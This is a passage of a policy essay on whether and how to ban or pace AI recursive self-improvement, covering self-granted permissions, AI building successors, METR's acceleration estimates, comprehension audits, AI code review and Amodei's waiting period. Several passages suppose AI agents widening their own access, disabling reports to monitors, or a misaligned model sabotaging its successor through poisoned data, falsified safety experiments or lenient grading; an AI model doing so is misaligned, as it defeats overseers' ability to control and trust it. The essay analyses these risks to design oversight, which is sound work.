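Some agents edit access settings as part of their work. An IT helpdesk agent, for example, might open shared folders to new employees. The rule doesn't apply here because these are other people's permissions. But if someone asks the agent to give a group called "helpdesk" access to the finance folder, and the agent's own account belongs to that group, the agent widens its own access by following the request.

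Forbidding helpdesk agents altogether would be excessive. A better rule would let the agent prepare such a change but require the access system to block it until a person with authority over the agent had confirmed it. The system would need to compare what the agent's account could reach before and after the change, because comparing only the settings listed under the agent's name would miss access that comes through the group. Many changes that reduce an agent's access could go through automatically, but one that stopped it from sending reports to its monitor should not.

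New tools can cause similar trouble without any change to the settings. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be harmless until the agent combines them. The permissions should therefore cover actions, such as sending customer data outside the company, whichever tools the agent uses.

Objectives are the hardest of the protected items to define. An agent revises its plans constantly, and a rule that counted every revised to-do list as a new objective would stop the agent from working. If the rule covered only the assignment written by the user or developer, it would miss the customer-service agent that began to pursue high ratings, because that agent's assignment never changed.

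The coding agent that came to refuse far fewer malicious requests would not have broken the rule either. Its memory could have made it less cautious without any change to the permissions and logs its developer set up. Regular safety tests and the ability to delete bad memories would do more to address this problem than the rule could.

The rule also places almost no limit on growth in capability. Under it, the coding agents in the Darwin and Mendel experiments could have made all the same gains, and a hyperagent could have kept rewriting its own improvement procedure. The rule is therefore easy to obey, and it protects people's ability to interrupt an agent that goes wrong. But it does not slow the acceleration that worries many supporters of a ban, and a control that works on today's agent may fail on a much more capable version.

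## AI systems that help to build their successors

An agent with frozen weights, no memory and no power over its own permissions can still work on making a better agent. This is ordinary work in an AI company. For example, an engineer might want the company's next model, N+1, to handle longer programming jobs, so she asks the current model, N, to write a program that picks out suitable training examples. N suggests forty small experiments to find the best mixture of examples and runs them overnight. It writes a few hundred thousand practice problems. Once training has started, N grades N+1's answers, and the training program turns the grades into rewards.

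Suppose a company uses an AI system, N, to help build its successor, N+1. If N+1 is better than N at programming, it will probably also be better at helping to build N+2. A ban on self-modification wouldn't cover this loop, because N itself doesn't change, and the company could even delete it once N+1 is built. Yet most people who worry about an intelligence explosion have something like this loop in mind.

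A rule that protects oversight controls wouldn't help much either, because N has permission to do all of this work, including the grading. An engineer can read the program that picks the examples, but there are too many grades for anyone to check them all. If N grades flattering answers slightly too high, N+1 will learn to flatter, and engineers won't be able to trace the habit to any line of code.

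### When the improver is a different system

A legislator who tried to close the gap by counting N and N+1 as one system would have trouble justifying it technically, because developers often train a new model from scratch. In that case, none of N+1's weights are copied from N, and the two may have little in common beyond a brand name and the people who made them.

The company may also run thousands of copies of N at once, some of them fine-tuned for particular jobs. After enough fine-tuning, the copy that grades answers may differ more in behavior from N than N does from its predecessor. Legislators would have to decide how much a copy can change before it counts as a different system.

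Much of the work doesn't need the newest model. A company could use last year's model, which costs less to run, for the practice problems, and a ban that covered only the company's best model wouldn't apply. It could also rent a rival's model. A start-up might use another firm's coding assistant to write the training code for its own model, and the other firm might never find out. If the new model turns out better than the assistant, AI has helped to build better AI, even though no system, and no company's set of systems, has improved itself.

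A better rule would drop the word "itself" and forbid any AI system from helping to develop a more capable one. That rule would cover copies, older models and rivals' models, but its scope would depend on what counts as "help".

### From compilers to research agendas

Software has long helped to improve software. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a chip, and rearranges them so that they run faster. Many compilers can translate their own source code. The standard way to build GCC, a widely used compiler, is to compile it three times, using each version to compile the next. The second version may run faster than the first, which is self-improvement in a plain sense, but the improvement stops there because the third version should match the second.

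Nobody wants to ban compiler optimisation, but it is hard to exclude from a definition of self-improvement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and compiler optimisation came up as a reason why any such definition would be hard to enforce. Code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as an engineer types, goes only slightly further, since the engineer accepts or rejects every suggestion.

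AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, goes much further. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next proposals. People choose the problem and write the test. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of the basic routines for training Gemini, Google's main family of models, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Genewein and colleagues write that it also improved circuits in production chips.

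AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini. This self-improvement loop is complete but very weak, because a 100-day training run would finish only one day early and there is a limit to how much faster a single routine can run.

At the far end, an AI would decide which research to do in the first place.

| Step | What the AI does | What people still decide |
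|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | Rearranges finished code by fixed rules | Everything else |
| Code completion | Suggests the next few lines | Whether to accept each suggestion |
| Engineering to order | Writes and debugs whole training programs | What to build and whether it works |
| Automated search | Proposes changes and keeps those that score best | The problem and the test |
| Data and grading | Writes training examples and grades the successor's answers | The guidelines, and which samples to check |
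| Experiments | Designs tests, runs them and interprets the results | The research questions |
| Research agenda | Chooses the questions and what goes into the successor | At most, whether to stop |

A company needn't climb these steps in order. The engineer in the opening example used several of them in one project.

### How far companies have gone

Anthropic has published the most about its own position. In June it said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, though The Decoder's headline put the figure at over 90 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

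Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, even though coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and found that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025.

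The staff's own estimates are hard to believe. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI altogether and every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this comparison and considers it very unlikely to hold.

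By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable unreleased model were reporting an average twelvefold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

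Even an accurate twelvefold figure could go with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would go

$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2$$

times as fast. The other 45 per cent might consist of waiting for experiments to finish, or for somebody to make a decision.

These figures measure how much work AI does or speeds up, not how much it directs. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher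 a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a less well-defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases don't settle much, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the outcome fits what 15 of the 25 researchers told Field and colleagues. They distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas.

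### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

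METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants.

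The number is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall estimate therefore ranges from 1.3 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post, adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes every developer's models. That might mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

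Anthropic's own estimates were lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, it acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. A later report, on Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

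The two organisations may disagree less than these numbers suggest. METR's 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause, whereas Anthropic's August statement was about the effect of AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, its contribution comes to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7,$$

which is still short of a doubling. Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that the company has also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

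A ban that took effect when AI doubled the pace of research would be hard to apply, because two expert teams with access to the same company's data could not agree whether AI had done so. A court would have to decide which models to include, which years to compare them with, and how much of the change to attribute to AI.

### Where a ban could begin

Engineering to order is the earliest step at which a ban might slow progress much. METR's findings support starting there, since the measured acceleration came mainly from assistance. But a company uses the same assistant for its payroll system and its training code, and if N fixes a fault in a program that moves data between computers, the fix may help customers and the training of N+1 equally. To apply the rule, an inspector would have to either forbid AI companies to use AI for programming at all or ask what each piece of code was for.

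Automated search is easier to describe, and an inspector could recognise it quickly. A model proposes candidates, a test scores them, and a program keeps the best one without anyone looking at the rest. However, engineers were using programs to search for better training settings long before language models. The product of a search such as AlphaEvolve's is also usually code that somebody can read and test before using it. Banning automated search would stop many gains of around 1 per cent and prevent little harm.

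The case for starting with data and grading is stronger. A flaw in N can pass into N+1 through either one without leaving a readable trace, and both happen at identifiable points in training, so an inspector would know where to look. But companies already rely on AI for both. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already making better training data for the next generation of models, because models that reason at length before answering produce material worth learning from. A complete ban would therefore outlaw much of how companies now train models. A narrower ban might forbid using a model as the only judge of its successor's conduct on matters of safety, such as whether it obeys an order to stop, while still allowing companies to use AI to mark mathematics.

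If the ban began with experiments, N could still write and debug whatever an engineer asked for but could not decide what to test or what a result meant. People would therefore stay familiar with how their models work. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the full research cycle, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them "by all means". The ban would face that pressure every day. It would also be hard to apply from the start, because an agent that debugs a training program constantly runs small experiments in which it changes a setting, looks at the result and draws a conclusion.

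A ban that began only when AI set the research agenda would be close to Bengio's ban on fully autonomous RSI. It would stop almost nothing today, so companies might accept it. But Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still choosing the research questions, and this ban would not have prevented that. METR similarly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much research might speed up before AI did all of it.

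Where a ban should start depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. Someone who mainly fears that AI will improve too fast has to start the ban early and accept a rule that covers everyday programming, or else limit speed directly, for example with a waiting period. The ban can start later if the main worry is hidden flaws, or a company that no longer understands its own models. It could then begin with the use of AI to grade safety and to choose what goes into the successor. This later start is much easier to put into law.

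### Does a concrete line miss the danger?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about the idea of red lines, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or non-profit organisations. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, though doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

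Although the researchers agreed about the danger, they split over red lines. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so support for one isn't quite support for a ban. The sample wasn't random, one person devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts. The study is therefore better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers hold each view.

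A forecasting researcher made the most probing of these arguments, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem. As a red line becomes more concrete, it corresponds less closely to the risk it is meant to address. A rule that no model may score above 90 per cent on a particular research test is easy to apply, but a model could exceed that score and be useless in a laboratory, or fall below it and still speed up the work of a thousand engineers.

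Another participant, from a leading AI company, thought that society might reach a threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". A few years ago, for example, a legislator might well have chosen AI writing 80 per cent of a company's code as a frightening threshold. Anthropic has since passed that figure, and it turned out to be rather little help in judging how fast the company was moving. A third researcher worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work, and that one drawn too late would be no use when people needed it. The timing is hard to get right even with forecasts. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

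Supporters of a ban can reply that every bright line comes to match the danger it targets only imperfectly. This is true of the blood-alcohol limit, which still saves lives because drivers know what it is and can't argue their way out of it. A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines to Field and colleagues as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description supporters could use to promote a ban.

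They can also point out that transparency has a weakness. METR had unusually deep access for its assessment, but the public received its conclusions without most of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but then the most useful facts will often be ones that nobody can publish, and even full disclosure wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants might now be less patient.

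The comparison with drink-driving is imperfect, though. A alcohol limit based on old research still works because alcohol affects drivers in much the same way every year, whereas methods of building AI change within months. A company with billions of dollars at stake can also reorganise its work to stay just below any line based on a particular technique or test score. The supporters' reply is therefore more convincing for a line based on who makes the decision, because an inspector can ask who chose what went into a model however the company built it. Even that line would fail if the person responsible accepted whatever N had put at the top of the list.

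## Human approval and waiting periods as conditions

A law that let AI improve AI "with human approval" would have to specify what the human does. Otherwise, an engineer could satisfy it by accepting whatever the model ranked first. A law could also require a waiting period, so that people had time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Companies could keep using AI in research under either condition.

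### What a person does when approving

The loosest approval rule would have a research director sign off on a whole project and see the results at the end. A stricter rule would have an engineer review each change before it takes effect. The strictest would require someone to understand the result well enough to explain what the team built, why it works and how it might fail. Reviewing each change doesn't guarantee that understanding, because an engineer could find nothing wrong with any of 500 changes and still not know how they work together. A small team might also understand a system thoroughly without having read every line of its code.

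Company figures can blur these differences. When Anthropic reports that Claude "led" a piece of work, a person has supervised it and approved the output. But the definition of "led" does not require that person to understand the work, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

The Beijing scientists, who wanted explicit human approval for any self-improvement, left the matter open too. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policy. It doesn't define approval, but its first recommendation is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of their work,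 including the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that measure risk. An approver would have to meet that standard too.

Someone who approved an experiment based on the model's own summary would not notice sabotage. A model with the wrong goals might put dangerous knowledge into its successor's training data, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when it grades another model. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

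They also want developers to have tools that catch AI agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorised. Companies should meet both standards by the time agents automate most of their internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point with a thought experiment: giving up its agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers. (Two further recommendations, on warning governments and on protecting software from theft, have a later deadline. They apply by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power and little human help.)

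Anthropic may already be close to the first point. If AI makes its research about 1.7 times as fast, a rough figure based on METR's assessment, then giving up AI would cut the pace by about 41 per cent. Laying off half the staff would probably cut it by less than half, because those who remained would have more chips each. Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds to help people discuss the risk, not to trigger action. But they warned in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started then would not have most of them ready before spring 2027.

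### A hundred reviewers or eight hundred

A rule that a person must review every change is easy to write, but the work grows with the number of changes. Suppose one person can properly review 10 changes a day, or one every 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. A company that makes 1,000 changes a day then needs 100 reviewers. If AI raises its output eightfold, about the rise in merged code that Anthropic has reported, it needs 800. If it kept only the original 100, they would have six minutes for each change, but the company's records would still show a human signature on every one.

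Something like this may be happening in public software projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code submitted to projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. In the later period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Other people still reviewed about 80 per cent of submissions that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, but left fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. On submissions with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level. This evidence is only suggestive, because fewer comments might partly reflect better code, and public projects aren't company laboratories.

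Some people inside the companies describe the same thing. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote this year that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Relying on AI may also make people worse reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

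### Testing whether anyone understands

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a "comprehension audit", which works rather like a thesis defence. An independent auditor inside the company picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes. The auditor asks them what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. They may use software to find and display their work, but they may not use AI to answer the questions.

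The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer each important question. The team needs to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process it followed thoroughly, and to be familiar with the results. It does not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what people in the industry generally understand.

A team that failed would have to pause further development of the work and any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

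Auditors only take a sample, so they can largely avoid the problem of the 800 reviewers. If a fraction $f$ of a company's work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would last three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is little time for a leading AI company. But the method has not been tried in the real world, and they acknowledge that if a pilot found no problems, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy.

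The exemption for the behaviour of trained models also limits what an audit can find. In the earlier example, an engineer's company uses its current model, N, to grade the answers of its successor, N+1. She could explain what instructions N received, how many of its grades people checked, and what they did when they disagreed. She would pass the audit even if N were rewarding flattery. An audit could expose a company that had lost track of its own methods, but it is much less likely to expose an unnoticed flaw in a process the company understands.

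### When another AI does the reviewing

A company with 8,000 changes a day will be tempted to let AI review them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that he and his coworkers have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced.

Suppose 80 of the 8,000 changes are faulty. An AI reviewer refers 400 suspicious changes to people, including 72 of the faulty ones, and passes the other 7,600, eight of which are faulty. Forty people could check the 400, but their reviews wouldn't reveal the eight missed faults, because they would see only the changes the AI referred. If another 40 people checked 400 changes picked at random from the rest, they would find a missed fault every two or three days on average, and could estimate how many the AI was missing. The company would need 80 reviewers, fewer than it started with.

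Random checks would help even more if the reviewing model tended to miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. If it missed all 80 faults, the random sample would contain about four of them every day. People would still need to understand the code to recognise them.

Bodkin and colleagues accept AI as an aid to human reviewers, but not as a replacement for human understanding until someone has made a strong case that such a replacement would be safe. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity, warns against policies that treat the use of AI to improve AI as a kind of sickness. Yet he also supports laws that would keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

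By that standard, AI review is compatible with human approval if people choose some of the changes they examine, look at the changes themselves and not just an AI's summary, and have the time and authority to refuse. An inspector might reasonably ask when they last refused a change, because a company's approvers probably weren't deciding much if they rejected nothing in a year of rapid change.

### Amodei's waiting period

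Human approval requires people to keep up with the models. A waiting period would delay when a new model can start speeding up research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei makes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier more generally.

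*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage on the speed limit, under which companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. It runs from routine jobs that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full RSI, which he thinks AI may soon be capable of and says would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Most candidate rules are attempts to set the point on this spectrum beyond which a model's help is too much. A waiting period instead prevents the newest model from helping straight away, without permanently forbidding any kind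 of help.

He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, had published a similar idea in August in *How to pace the US frontier*. Bodkin and colleagues describe its proposals as a mandatory delay before a model may be used for AI research, and caps on the computing power used to make models more capable.

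Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it bars the model from research on future models, except for safety work. The company may lengthen the period later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that Anthropic separately delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

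### What a wait does to the loop

If a company takes $L$ days to build a generation and must then wait $w$ days before the new model can help with the next, the number of generations it can complete in a year is

$$\frac{365}{L+w}.$$

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, puts the time between new models at three to four months, down from six to nine before reasoning models arrived, and says it might fall to one or two. The first row below sets $L$ to 120 days, in line with the current interval. The second sets it to 10 days, an invented figure for a loop running far faster than today's.

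| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 a year | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait removes a third of the generations in the slow case and about six-sevenths in the fast case. Even if AI could build a successor in an afternoon, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait therefore has the most effect when AI builds successors fastest, and nobody has to measure that speed, as they would for a ban that began when AI doubled the pace of research.

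In practice, however, the company would keep working with its previous model during the wait, when the table counts no progress. If that model is two-thirds as useful as the new one, the company can do 40 days' worth of the next generation's work during a 60-day wait. It then does the remaining 80 days' worth with the new model. Each generation therefore takes 140 days instead of 180, which allows 2.6 generations a year instead of 2.0.

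In the fast case the difference is even greater. A generation that takes 10 days with the newest model might take 15 with the one before, so the company could finish another generation, and perhaps several, before the first wait was over. The wait ensures that every model helping to build new ones is at least 60 days old, which prevents each gain from feeding straight into the next, but it doesn't strictly cap the number of new models.

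Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pre-training would add only two or three days of delay, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses how uncertain these figures are, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement.

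Lifland welcomes the proposal but would prefer a longer wait and caps on the computing power used for AI research. The caps could have a much larger effect. A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research, including its final training runs, would go through an AI takeoff about six times more slowly (80 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 8). This estimate also comes from a model, and a tenfold cut would burden a company far more than a two-month wait.

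### Too weak, or too much power for officials

Several critics think the wait is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The arithmetic supports him at today's speeds. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and a 60-day wait cuts that pace by a third, the company still moves 1.33 times as fast as it used to, even if older models do nothing during the wait. Amodei would presumably answer that the wait is meant for the faster loop that may come next, and that an agency could lengthen it.

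Lifland disagrees with him about how much time people need. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage alone without losing its lead over China. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. His answer would show whether the other two reasons are enough for him to oppose a pause without the worry about China.

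The American lead over Chinese companies matters for a waiting period too. Amodei describes even Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A law would impose the same wait on all American developers, so none would fall behind another. But if it slowed them by a third while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the lead would shrink by four months a year and disappear in one and a half to three years. Older models would reduce this loss, just as they reduce the effect of the limit itself.

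Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can judge the future dangers of individual models. According to Common Dreams, they warn that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan to let the government block unsafe models. It is weaker against a fixed wait, which applies to every significantly more capable model whether or not anyone thinks it dangerous. It applies again when the agency decides whether to extend the wait, because officials would then have to judge the model's dangers.

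Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the regulator. He also says the largest companies will write the rules to keep others out. A fixed waiting period would leave officials little discretion, but the power to extend it could let them hold back one company and not another. Congress could set the grounds and a maximum for extensions in the law itself. That might also help with limits on how American agencies make rules, which *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies as the largest obstacle to approval schemes in American law. A waiting period would mostly restrict the companies at the frontier, so it would give smaller ones time to catch up rather than keep them out.

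The other complaint, from Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law and AI, is about Anthropic itself. Bullock agrees with much of the essay but says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have done none of this. By his account, the draft would also have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. The test is fair, since Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, but a waiting period could be a good idea even if Anthropic did not support the bill.

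Mowshowitz questions whether companies would comply. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law while keeping a separate policy, and he concludes that companies will give regulators one document and follow another if they need to. He also thinks that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised. A company could likewise observe a waiting period only on paper, particularly if the law left its main terms vague.

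### Which model is new?

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each counts as new and the clock starts at release, a 60-day wait would have kept all four out of capability research until at least mid-December. If only the first counts, the other three could have been used in that research immediately, even if one of them was much better than the first.

"Significantly greater capabilities" needs a measure and a starting point. Since small gains add up, the starting point should be the last version that completed a waiting period. Suppose a model counted as new when it scored at least 5 points higher than that version on an agreed index. If three updates each added 2 points, the third would trigger the rule. The rule would not cover improvements outside the weights, because nobody would normally call an old model with a better scaffold a new model.

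The start of the waiting period is also hard to set. Hyperdimensional describes how OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions of the same model. If the wait begins when training ends, the rule doesn't cover this use. If every intermediate version has to wait, engineers can't use a half-trained model to find out what is going wrong with its own training. A sensible compromise might let them use it to diagnose problems but not to write code or choose data.

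Counting the waiting period from the end of training also means that it adds less delay than its full length. A 60-day wait delays a company by only 15 days if it would have spent 45 days testing the model before using it for research. That isn't necessarily a fault, since much of the wait is meant for testing. But Anthropic's 14 days might add no delay for a model that needed two weeks of testing anyway.

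### Which research has to wait?

Read literally, a ban on using a new model to make future ones more capable covers even the data-filtering code that Amodei calls mundane. The exemption for safety work, by contrast, could allow work that also improves capabilities. If a new model finds a better way to get its successor to follow instructions, the successor will probably be both safer and more useful. Repairing a computing cluster's security may also make training more reliable.

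The same difficulties make a permanent ban on AI-assisted research hard to write, but mistakes do less harm under a waiting period. If the law wrongly classes a harmless job as capability research, the previous model can do it, or the new one can do it two or three months later. Legislators could therefore use a broad definition. They might bar a new model from writing any code or data that goes into training, but let safety researchers test it and use it to look for flaws in existing systems. A company could enforce most of this by denying the model permission to change the relevant files, much as it would protect an agent's approval limits.

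A rival could rent a new model during the waiting period and use it for its own research. The duty to wait would therefore have to apply to every frontier developer and to any new model it used, including other companies' models.

The value of a waiting period also depends on what people do during it. At the pace planned for the pilot, two experienced auditors could complete about 17 comprehension audits in 60 days. If a quarter of the work would fail, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. In Anthropic's 14 days they could complete four audits, which would lower the chance to 68 per cent. Under Amodei's proposal, the wait would end on schedule unless an agency extended it, even if nobody had carried out an audit. A law could instead keep the model out of capability research until the team had passed the audits, but that would be a licensing system in which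 auditors decided when a company's research could speed up.

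## The early-warning value of a ban and the detection of breaches

A supporter of a ban can accept that the first AI to improve itself without people might do no harm, and still want a line there because crossing it would show that danger was near. Similarly, when a river reaches the red mark on a flood gauge, no houses have flooded yet, but people know it is time to carry their furniture upstairs.

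For a ban to work as an early warning, self-improvement would have to come before the dangerous capabilities, and crossing the line would have to be a distinct event rather than a gradual change. Somebody outside the company developing the AI would have to see the breach, and people would need the time and authority to respond.

### Whether the danger comes later

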